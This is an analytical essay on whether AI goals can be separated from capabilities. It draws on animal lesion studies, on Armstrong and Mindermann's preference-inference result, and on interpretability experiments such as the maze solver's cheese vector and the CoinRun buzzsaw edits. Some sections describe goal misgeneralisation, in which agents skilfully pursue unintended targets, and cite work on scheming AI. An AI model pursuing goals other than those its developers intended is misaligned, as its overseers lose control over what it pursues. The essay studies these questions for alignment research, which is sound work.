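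Pressing a lever also takes little skill. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* used a harder task, learning a sequence of actions, and found that neither prelimbic nor infralimbic lesions affected learning. Together with Killcross and Coutureau's results, this suggests that prelimbic damage can disrupt a goal's influence and leave skill intact. The dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum did affect sequence learning, in opposite ways, so lesions there may change skill as well as control.

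A double dissociation between goals and skills would also need a lesion that left a rat clumsy at the task but still less willing to work for food it no longer wanted. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports a fairly close case in monkeys. Lesions low on the side of the frontal lobes impaired the monkeys' use of a strategy to earn rewards but not their response to devaluation. Lesions just above the eyes, in the orbital cortex, had the opposite effects. The two tasks were scored separately, so these results aren't just two interpretations of the same measurement. But each lesion group had only three monkeys. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between the groups on devaluation, while an exact calculation, more suitable for such small groups, gives 0.1.

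In 2026 Nozomi Asaoka, Diane Pagano and Yasunori Hayashi separated two aspects of habit in mice: strategy and amount of activity. They first trained the mice to be goal-directed, then gave them four days of training that encouraged habits, according to Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026). Connections from the anterior cingulate cortex to the retrosplenial cortex weakened as the habit formed. A different pathway, from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum, determined how much each mouse performed the habit. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Dual Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation*, undoing the changes in either pathway altered only one of the two aspects.

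This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than devaluation scores alone, because the two measures can vary independently. But the amount of activity isn't a capability either, since a mouse that performs an action half as often may be just as good at it.

### Complications in the rat brain

Killcross and Coutureau made their lesions before training, so the rats with prelimbic lesions may never have learned the link between pressing and food. The thesis *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* tested this by temporarily switching off the prelimbic cortex at different stages. It concludes that the area is crucial only temporarily, while rats acquire goal-directed pressing. If so, trained rats do not store the goal in the prelimbic cortex.

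Infralimbic cortex seems to matter later. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to suppress it in mice at the moment of each press, after the habit had formed. The mice became sensitive again to whether pressing brought food, which suggests that the habit had overridden goal-directed control without erasing it. Suppressing a region after training is a closer parallel to ablating a trained network than lesioning it before training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that moving the animal to a new place or giving it an unexpected reward can be enough to restore goal-directed control without intervening in the brain.

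Goal-directed control also depends on more than one area. *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* describes rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex on one side of the brain and to part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, on the other. The experimenters also cut the main connection between the two sides. Each rat still had one working copy of each area, but the two could no longer communicate. The rats learned to press normally but did not respond to devaluation the way the controls did. Researchers who studied only prelimbic lesions could easily mistake one part of this circuit for the place where the goal is stored.

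*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* reports a further case, in mice with lesions in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Intact mice pressed the lever in a goal-directed way in a box with a ratio schedule and out of habit in a box with an interval schedule. The lesioned mice pressed out of habit in both boxes, though they ate as much as the intact mice during the meal before the test.

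Other results fit the simple division less well. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal lesions did not press less when free food made pressing pointless (zero ΔP). But the rats did learn to stop when pressing prevented food from arriving (negative ΔP), so they could evidently still learn something about the consequences of pressing.

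*Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of research on habit and alcoholism, points to a conflict with work on extinction, the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded. That work suggests that the prelimbic cortex promotes responding and the infralimbic cortex suppresses it. Devaluation tests take place in extinction, so an infralimbic lesion might increase pressing simply by removing this suppression. In Killcross and Coutureau's experiment, rats with infralimbic lesions pressed the long-trained lever more than controls did when its food was still attractive. A general increase in pressing could make a small effect of devaluation easier to see, but it wouldn't explain why the rats pressed less for one food than for the other. The review suggests that each task may depend on its own small group of cells, scattered across several areas. A lesion that destroys a whole area would then damage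 several of these groups at once.

### When habits fail to appear

The standard account also says that control shifts to habit with training. Earlier researchers did not always find this even in rats, and it has been hard to show in people. In one of five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and told the students that this wrist was safe. If long training creates habits, the students with 99 trials should have pressed the useless pedal more often, but they did not. The other four experiments, two of which were attempts to repeat the only earlier success in people, also showed no stronger habits after longer training.

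Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered experiment and again found no overall effect of training. The preprint *Habits Need Time* suggests that people who seem to act out of habit after brief training may still want the food because the devaluation did not work. Killcross and Coutureau could rule this out by seeing what their rats ate.

Averages may also mislead about how habits form. If ten rats each switch suddenly to habit on different days, their average will change gradually. Moore, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a way to track this change in individual mice, and the final version of their paper, which SciTechDaily dates to March 2026, reports that the transitions are abrupt. Some mice later switched back. The difficulties in people and the sudden switches in mice cast doubt on the idea that repetition steadily builds habit. They are weaker evidence against the lesion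 results, which compared animals with the same training.

### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

Outcome devaluation carries over to artificial networks better than the rat anatomy does. It lowers an outcome's value but leaves the required action the same, so a difference in behaviour between the valued and devalued conditions can't be due to a lack of skill. If an ablation removed this difference but left the agent just as good at reaching the outcome, it would have disrupted the goal's influence on behaviour.

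Suppose an agent has learned to collect red and blue tokens, which take the same moves to reach. The experimenter makes red tokens worthless, freezes the weights so that the agent can't learn during the test, and counts how many of each colour it collects. Freezing the weights serves roughly the same purpose as withholding food during the test in rat experiments.

The agent also needs some input showing that red tokens are now worthless. A rat gets this information by eating until it is full. But for many game-playing agents, reward only adjusts the weights during training and is never part of the input. If the experimenter freezes the weights and then changes the reward, such an agent will keep collecting red tokens exactly as before. It would look as if it were acting from habit, although it had received no information about the change. The test only makes sense if the new value reaches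 the agent through something it can observe, such as a fuel gauge, an instruction or, for a language model, new beliefs about what its answers will lead to.

The experimenter would also need an equivalent of offering the rats both foods, such as asking the agent whether red or blue tokens are worth more. If an ablated agent answers correctly but keeps collecting red tokens, it is much like the rats with prelimbic lesions. If it keeps collecting red tokens and also answers incorrectly, the ablation may have damaged its ability to read the gauge or the instruction, so the experimenter can't conclude anything about its goal from the test.

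## Why behaviour alone does not fix a system's goals

An agent that keeps collecting worthless red tokens may be acting from habit, or it may like red tokens for a reason the experimenter never considered. The devaluation test supports the habit explanation only if we assume that the agent wanted the tokens for their value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is always needed, because even knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation is not enough to work out its goals.

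### One equation with two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, so it includes the agent's skill as well as its mistakes and biases. The policy π is the full list of what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

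p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. It can go left or right, and it always goes to the coin. Each row of the table describes a planner and a reward function that together fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for going the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
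| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule, "go to the coin" | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |

An agent that reaches a coin may want nothing, want the coin, or want to avoid the coin and be very bad at avoiding it. The same three kinds of explanation fit any policy π. The first is a planner that does what π does whatever the reward. The second is a planner that maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for everything else. The third is a planner that minimises the negative of that reward. If a robot drives into a wall every Tuesday, then under the second explanation it wants to hit the wall on Tuesdays.

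Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two milder problems. The first is that doubling every reward leaves an agent's choices the same, which is harmless because its preferences stay in the same order. The second is that several goals may predict the same behaviour in one setting, but observing the agent in other settings can show which is right. Observing the agent further doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the policy π already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

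### Preferring the simplest pair

Occam's razor, which here means choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, a list of actions for every situation need not be longer than "wants coins and plans well", because a short program may generate the list. If 50 lines of code for finding a coin and walking to it generate the whole policy, then the planner that ignores the reward can consist of those same 50 lines, paired with a reward of zero.

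To make the argument general, write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. Anyone with a program for a pair (p, R) can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a few more lines. Anyone with a program for π can build each of the pairs in the table, again with a few more lines. If c is the larger of these two small additions, then for every pair (p, R) that fits the policy,

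K(pair from the table) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

So no explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler than the ones in the table. A sensible account of a human is probably more complicated, because it also has to include which choices are mistakes and how bad they are, and π doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally but do not prove it.

Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one that gives their favoured answer a one-character name, but that would amount to putting the answer in by hand.

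People do often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, and think that a few of them, plus enough data, might let us infer the rest.

### The same problem after a lesion

An ablation gives the researcher a second policy to compare with the original. Suppose that after a lesion, the agent in the corridor always goes left, wherever the coin is. Its goal may now be to reach the left end. Or its goal may still be to reach the coin, but it can no longer detect where the coin is and goes left by default.

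The coin can be in two places and the agent has two possible actions, so the agent could follow only four policies after a lesion. Each policy can be explained either by the agent's goals or by its capabilities.

| Behaviour after the lesion | If the planner is intact, the agent wants | If the goal is intact, the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the coin | The coin | Works normally |
| Goes away from the coin | To avoid the coin | Confuses left and right |
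| Always goes left | To be at the left end | Can't locate the coin and defaults to left |
| Always goes right | To be at the right end | Can't locate the coin and defaults to right |

Behaviour can never contradict the assumption that lesions spare the planner, or the assumption that they spare the goal. This is a problem for a study of separability, which is meant to find out whether a lesion can change either the planner or the goal and spare the other.

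Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a similar case in people, where an AI can override a person's behaviour, perhaps through brain surgery, so that the person acts as a perfect maximiser of some new reward. The person may still be rational and have new desires, or may have the same desires as before but no longer control their own behaviour. The behaviour fits both explanations. Most people would probably prefer the second if the surgery was forced on someone, but that is a judgement about which desires are really the person's own.

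### What the location of the lesion adds

A researcher who ablates a network has more information than its policy alone provides, because they know which units they removed and can observe the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such knowledge can help, and illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

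Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning could tell the two versions of her apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of it, and the units of a trained network have no labels.

Suppose the units that the researcher removed from the corridor agent had been more active when the coin was on the left. They might have represented where the coin was or where the agent was going. In the intact agent these always matched, so the units' activity on ordinary runs can't show which one they represented. To test this, the researcher could put a coin at one end and something the agent prefers, such as a key, at the other. If the units' activity still depends on where the coin is, removing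 them probably damaged the agent's ability to locate it. If it depends on where the key is instead, the units represent either the agent's destination or just its next movement. A detour could distinguish these two, because the agent would first have to move away from its destination.

Knowing where a lesion was made can therefore make some explanations of a change in behaviour much less plausible. If the lesion was confined to units that only drive the wheels, the change is unlikely to be due to a new goal. But even if some units are necessary for reaching the coin, their location alone doesn't show that they are the desire for the coin.

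### A goal shows only through a capability

A double dissociation between goals and capabilities requires two lesions, and the one that changes the goal is easier to detect. If an agent that used to collect coins now walks efficiently to keys, we can see both its new target and its intact skill in the same run.

It is harder to show that an agent has lost a skill but kept its goal, because a goal can show only through some capability. If an agent can't act at all, its behaviour is the same whatever its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a stone that craves cheese. Because the stone can't move, it does as well as any stone could at getting cheese, but a stone without the craving would behave the same way.

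A milder lack of capability can also be mistaken for a weaker goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. It would be odd to conclude that the model's goal was weaker on larger grids.

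Rajcic and Søgaard describe one approach to this problem. An evaluator first measures what a model can do in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. After an ablation, the evaluator would have to measure the abilities again. This approach helps, but the first measurement already assumes that the model is trying to perform well.

Partial damage is more informative than total damage, because an agent that still acts can make errors, and the errors may still aim at the target. Imagine a robot arm that reaches for a cup. If *b* is the distance from the cup to the average place where the hand lands, and *s* measures how widely the hand scatters around that average, then

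mean squared error = b² + s²

Suppose one lesion makes the hand scatter by 10 cm around the cup, and another makes it land exactly 10 cm to the left every time. Both give a mean squared error of 100 cm². The scattered reaches suggest that the arm still aims at the cup but has become unsteady. The steady miss could mean that the arm has a new target or that it is out of adjustment. Moving the cup 30 cm would help to settle this. If the hand still lands 10 cm to the left of the cup, the cup's position is still guiding it. If the hand lands in the old place, the cup's position no longer affects where it goes.

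This evidence is good by ordinary standards, but it depends on a normative assumption. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, someone could insist that the arm's goal is to land 10 cm to the left of cups. We reject this because that would be a strange goal for an arm trained to pick up cups.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies a similar division to the errors of language models. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from scatter (variance) rather than consistent mistakes (bias). *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a problem with using this measure for models that give one definite answer each time. If such a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts all its error as scatter. A model that is right 9 times out of 10 therefore scores about 1, and so does one that is right 4 times out of 10 and gives each of two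 wrong answers 3 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer 7 times out of 10 and the right one 3 times scores about 0.43.

An ablation could therefore greatly increase a model's errors without changing its score, so a researcher should report the amounts of bias and scatter as well as their ratio. Errors can also be consistent without being aimed, since the arm that always lands to the left of the cup may only be out of adjustment.

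Arghal and colleagues found errors that did seem to have a direction. In some of their mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal on 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of its non-optimal moves headed towards the key. The success rate alone would not have shown this attraction. The 75% is weaker evidence if the key and the goal lay in opposite directions, because nearly every wrong move would then head towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key on 67.3% of runs.

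A researcher can also test for the goal using a different capability, as Killcross and Coutureau did when they checked which food their rats ate. An agent that can no longer navigate a maze might still choose the coin if the experimenter puts a coin and a key directly in front of it.

### Whether networks have goals as parts

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on the goal being a part that developers can change. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a target and looks for ways to reach it. He also assumes the AI will have an internal concept of something its developers would like it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". The developers would find both and make the concept the target of the search, and the AI would then use all its existing skill to pursue it. Wentworth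 accepts that either assumption could fail, and that the developers would still have to choose a good target.

Wentworth's best evidence for a search process of this kind is that people seem to have one. In the discussion below his post, he lists tasks a colleague has had to do at work, such as finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Nobody could have a specialised routine for every such task. Critics reply that efficient systems use shortcuts that suit a particular goal. For example, a chess program's methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would be of little use if its goal became to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answers that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination.

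Some agents may lack the search process. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested the proposal on a small game-playing agent and found only reflexes for particular goals, and small sets of weights could strengthen these reflexes.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that goals are underlying parts of a network. In their view, a trained network has many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and saying that it has a goal just summarises the resulting behaviour. They argue that training on particular tasks should favour networks without a replaceable goal. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that one.

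Belrose and Pope also argue that a part with an explicit objective need not determine the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model writes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. Its choice depends on what the language model tends to write as well as on the classifier. If the language model wrote vastly more plans, the system might pick one that fools the classifier, such as an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

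This is a good argument against treating any internal scoring system as the system's true goal, but not against the system having separate parts. Someone could remove the classifier, or replace it with one that estimates cost, without affecting the language model's skill at writing plans. A lesion study would find a real division between the two, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the system's goal was to avoid lawsuits.

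The section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* of Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a range of possibilities between these views. At the clean end, an AI has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing the contents of the slot redirects the engine. At the messy end, its apparent goals come from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in the middle. People can pursue almost any task someone describes to them, but they also reach for a cookie without deciding to.

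He gives an example of how values and skills can mix. Bob, who loves animals, takes a job on a factory farm to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals but enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally fit and intelligent, yet Fred will probably do the job better, because the work upsets and distracts Bob. If a lesion removed Bob's compassion, he might stop donating and also become better at the job. A researcher would then see both his goal and his performance change, and would have no way to change one without the other.

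Carlsmith suggests that the need to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about goals, while the need to work quickly in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. If he is right, an agent trained on one kind of maze is a poor guide to whether a general assistant has a separable goal. Goals could also be separable in some parts of a network but not in others.

### Reading the task from 1,000 networks

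Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals directly in networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. The tasks drew their data points from different pairs of bell-curve distributions, and both were easy enough for every network to learn. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained other classifiers, called probes, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable test, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

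The result shows that these probes couldn't recover the task from the weights, not that the information was missing. A network's weights determine everything it does. If the two tasks require different answers, one could identify a network's task by running it on examples of both and seeing which it gets right. If the same answers work for both tasks, the networks don't differ in any way that matters here.

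A system's goals are also hard to find in its raw weights. A network with ten hidden units can have them in 3,628,800 different orders and still compute exactly the same thing, so a probe that learns what to expect from unit 4 in one network will be wrong about most others. Networks can also do the same task by different mechanisms, as He and colleagues found in language models. An ablation study does not need a code that all networks share, because it tests whether one trained network has a part whose ablation changes its goal but spares its skill. That part could be in a different place in every network.

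The classifiers are also a weak test of goals because they only sort points into groups. They don't act or bring about outcomes that could be better or worse, so "goal" here just means the task that a network learned. The experiment is a fair warning against expecting to find a goal by looking at a list of weights, but we can learn little from it about agents that choose between outcomes.

Arghal and colleagues had more success with a single language model by probing its internal activity instead of its weights. They recovered a rough map of the grid that included the goal square and the model's own position, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But the model's input already showed where the goal square was. A model could represent the square's position without using it, so this result alone doesn't show that the representation controls what the model pursues.

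### How goals combine

A part that holds a goal should do more than switch on a particular behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will build up their training distance gradually. If they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch.

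Combining two goals is different from combining the behaviours that serve them. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Its best routes to the large cheese bend in different directions to pass the small ones. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese and make it miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a new route to collect all three cheeses.

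This suggests a test for a part suspected of holding an agent's goal. If a researcher sets that part to represent two targets at once and the agent plans a sensible route to both, the part is probably supplying targets to a planner. Failure would be weaker evidence against a separate goal, because a satellite navigation device with room for only one destination can't plan a route to both Leeds and York, even though it stores the destination separately from its route planner.

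A fairer test would require the agent to use new knowledge. The researcher could insert a target that the agent has never pursued, block the usual way to it and let the agent see the obstruction. If the agent finds another way, it is using the inserted target together with what it knows about the maze. If it keeps walking into the obstruction, the researcher may only have triggered a habit of moving in that direction, or the agent may be bad at detours. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher should first check that the agent can get round the same obstruction to reach its usual target.

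## Game-playing agents: a maze solver that stops seeking its target

An agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to reach the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent scores badly because it competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or moves aimlessly. Early attempts to find and remove a goal inside a trained network started with their agents.

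### A coin and a piece of cheese

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they then moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

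During the original training, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either. The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's network also had a critic, an output that estimates future reward and guides the training of the actor, the output that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was there. The actor went straight past this spot, even though a critic might seem an obvious place to look for a goal. After training, the critic's output doesn't affect the agent's moves, so ablating it would not change them.

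Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

They also proposed telling the two kinds of failure apart by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a simple grid, a path to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

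These experiments show a dissociation in behaviour but not in mechanism. Moving the coin ruined the agent's score without impairing its running and jumping. However, nobody damaged the network, and the same weights produced both the skilful movement and the wrong destination. An agent that followed the rule "go right and jump over anything in the way" would behave in much the same way without storing a target anywhere, like the navigation device that contained only a list of turns.

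### Channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's maze networks. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach it when the cheese was close to the fork or to the corner. Using three such distances, Mini and colleagues could predict the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy.

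The network is convolutional, so each layer produces a set of channels, each a grid of activity laid out roughly like the picture of the maze. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 units. Mini and colleagues looked through them by eye and found 11 in which the activity followed the cheese when they moved it.

They checked these channels by activation patching, which replaced the channels' activity with activity from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was in a different place.

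As a control, they patched 11 other channels chosen at random. The table gives the average change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, and it mattered less than the results at forks might suggest. These channels also had a larger effect than the others when the cheese was in the same place. They may carry other information too, or the selection may have favoured influential channels.

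The most striking result came from changing a single number. When Mini and colleagues set one unit in channel 55 to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each correct move along the shortest path to the chosen square:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Even with a 0.695 chance of making each correct move, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after some pauses and detours.

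The mouse was hardest to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues patched in activity from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The channels can be given new values, as one would expect of a separable goal component, but they only partly control where the mouse goes.

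### Subtracting the cheese

Setting the whole of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese, with no other obvious effect. A much stronger intervention used all 128 channels. Mini and colleagues recorded their activity with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without. The difference is the "cheese vector":

v = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

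They then subtracted *v* from the activity at every step. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse headed for the top right instead, and the probability of other moves, such as standing still, hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

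This looks like a lesion that removes a goal and spares a skill. The evidence about skill is somewhat indirect because it comes from the probabilities of individual moves. A count of how often the mouse completed the route to the corner would be more convincing. But a mouse that could no longer navigate would be very unlikely to switch so cleanly from one route to the other.

Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the top right corner by comparing mazes with and without an open path to it. Adding the vector drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. So even for the network's two apparent targets, they had only half of a double dissociation, because they could remove the attraction of the cheese but not that of the corner.

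### Blind to the cheese or indifferent to it

Subtracting the vector may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing its goals. An intact mouse goes towards the top right when there is no cheese in the maze, so a mouse that couldn't detect the cheese would do the same.

At the starting square, this explanation is true by arithmetic:

h(cheese, start) − v = h(no cheese, start)

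At the starting square, the later layers receive exactly what they would if the maze contained no cheese. At other squares their input may differ from this, because *v* comes from the starting square. Still, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese in several mazes, though not in a few others.

Two other findings also suggest that the vector signals where the cheese is rather than how much the mouse wants it. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, though it should have if the vector represented the strength of a desire. A mouse that can already see the cheese might gain nothing from a second signal that it is there. The vector also worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, a limit that a general desire for cheese shouldn't have. Mini and colleagues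 think that subtracting the vector probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location, though they don't think this is the whole explanation.

The distinction between perception and motive may mean little in such a simple agent. If the network uses the position of the cheese only to go there, the signal that locates the cheese is also what attracts the mouse. In that case, the subtraction cannot have removed the motive and spared the perception, so the result doesn't help the case for separability.

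An experimenter could test whether an ablated agent can no longer detect the cheese or has just stopped seeking it. The agent would first be trained on two tasks, fetching the cheese or fetching a key without touching the cheese, with a light at the edge of the screen indicating which to do. The two explanations then predict different behaviour after an ablation.

| What the ablation removed | Told to fetch the cheese | Told to fetch the key and avoid the cheese |
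| --- | --- | --- |
| The ability to see cheese | Fails to find it | Fetches the key but blunders into the cheese |
| The goal of fetching cheese | Doesn't go to it | Fetches the key and goes round the cheese |

As with the fuel gauge in a devaluation test, the experimenter should also check that the agent can still read the light, for example by using it to signal which of two keys to fetch.

### Blind to buzzsaws

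The opposite lesion would damage a skill and leave the agent pursuing the same target. The nearest early example is an experiment in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) on another agent that played CoinRun. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that responded to particular objects and affected the critic's estimate of success. They then edited the next layer's weights so that one of these directions no longer affected it, either the one for buzzsaws (stationary hazards) or the one for enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, broken down by what the agent hit.

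| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent still completed about 87% of levels after the buzzsaw edit and 94% after the enemy edit, so it could evidently still run, jump and reach the coin. The enemy edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

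The last row shows how much of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws remained after the edit. Making buzzsaws completely invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, or about 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues could not raise this share above about 50% without harming other abilities, which suggests that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

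The two edits do form a cross-over. Both were made to the same network and tested on a large sample of levels, and other failures were recorded. But they separate two capabilities, avoiding buzzsaws and avoiding left-moving enemies, and neither removed a goal.

The buzzsaw edit and the cheese vector come from different networks playing different games, so although one could be read as removing a skill and the other a goal, together they don't show a double dissociation. Nobody measured whether the buzzsaw edit would spare the maze solver's attraction to cheese, or whether the cheese vector would spare the other agent's ability to dodge. Showing a double dissociation between goals and capabilities would require making each lesion in a separate copy of the same agent, then measuring both the goal and the skill in each copy.

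The two interventions are also more alike than this comparison suggests. Each makes an agent respond less to one kind of object, though we tend to call the result a lost goal for cheese and a lost skill for buzzsaws. The CoinRun agent may still have seen buzzsaws but stopped treating them as bad. This is plausible because Hilton and colleagues chose the direction partly for its effect on the critic, and the number of collisions can't rule it out.

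### Plans and targets in newer work

Researchers have since studied agents that have to plan or choose between several targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make a solution impossible. Simple probes could predict from the network's activity for each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The same kind of probe did much worse when given only the picture of the board.

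Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and revised any that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by altering these planned routes. This is good evidence that a trained network can contain an editable plan, but a plan is different from a goal. The agent's aim is the same in every puzzle, and the targets are visible on the board.

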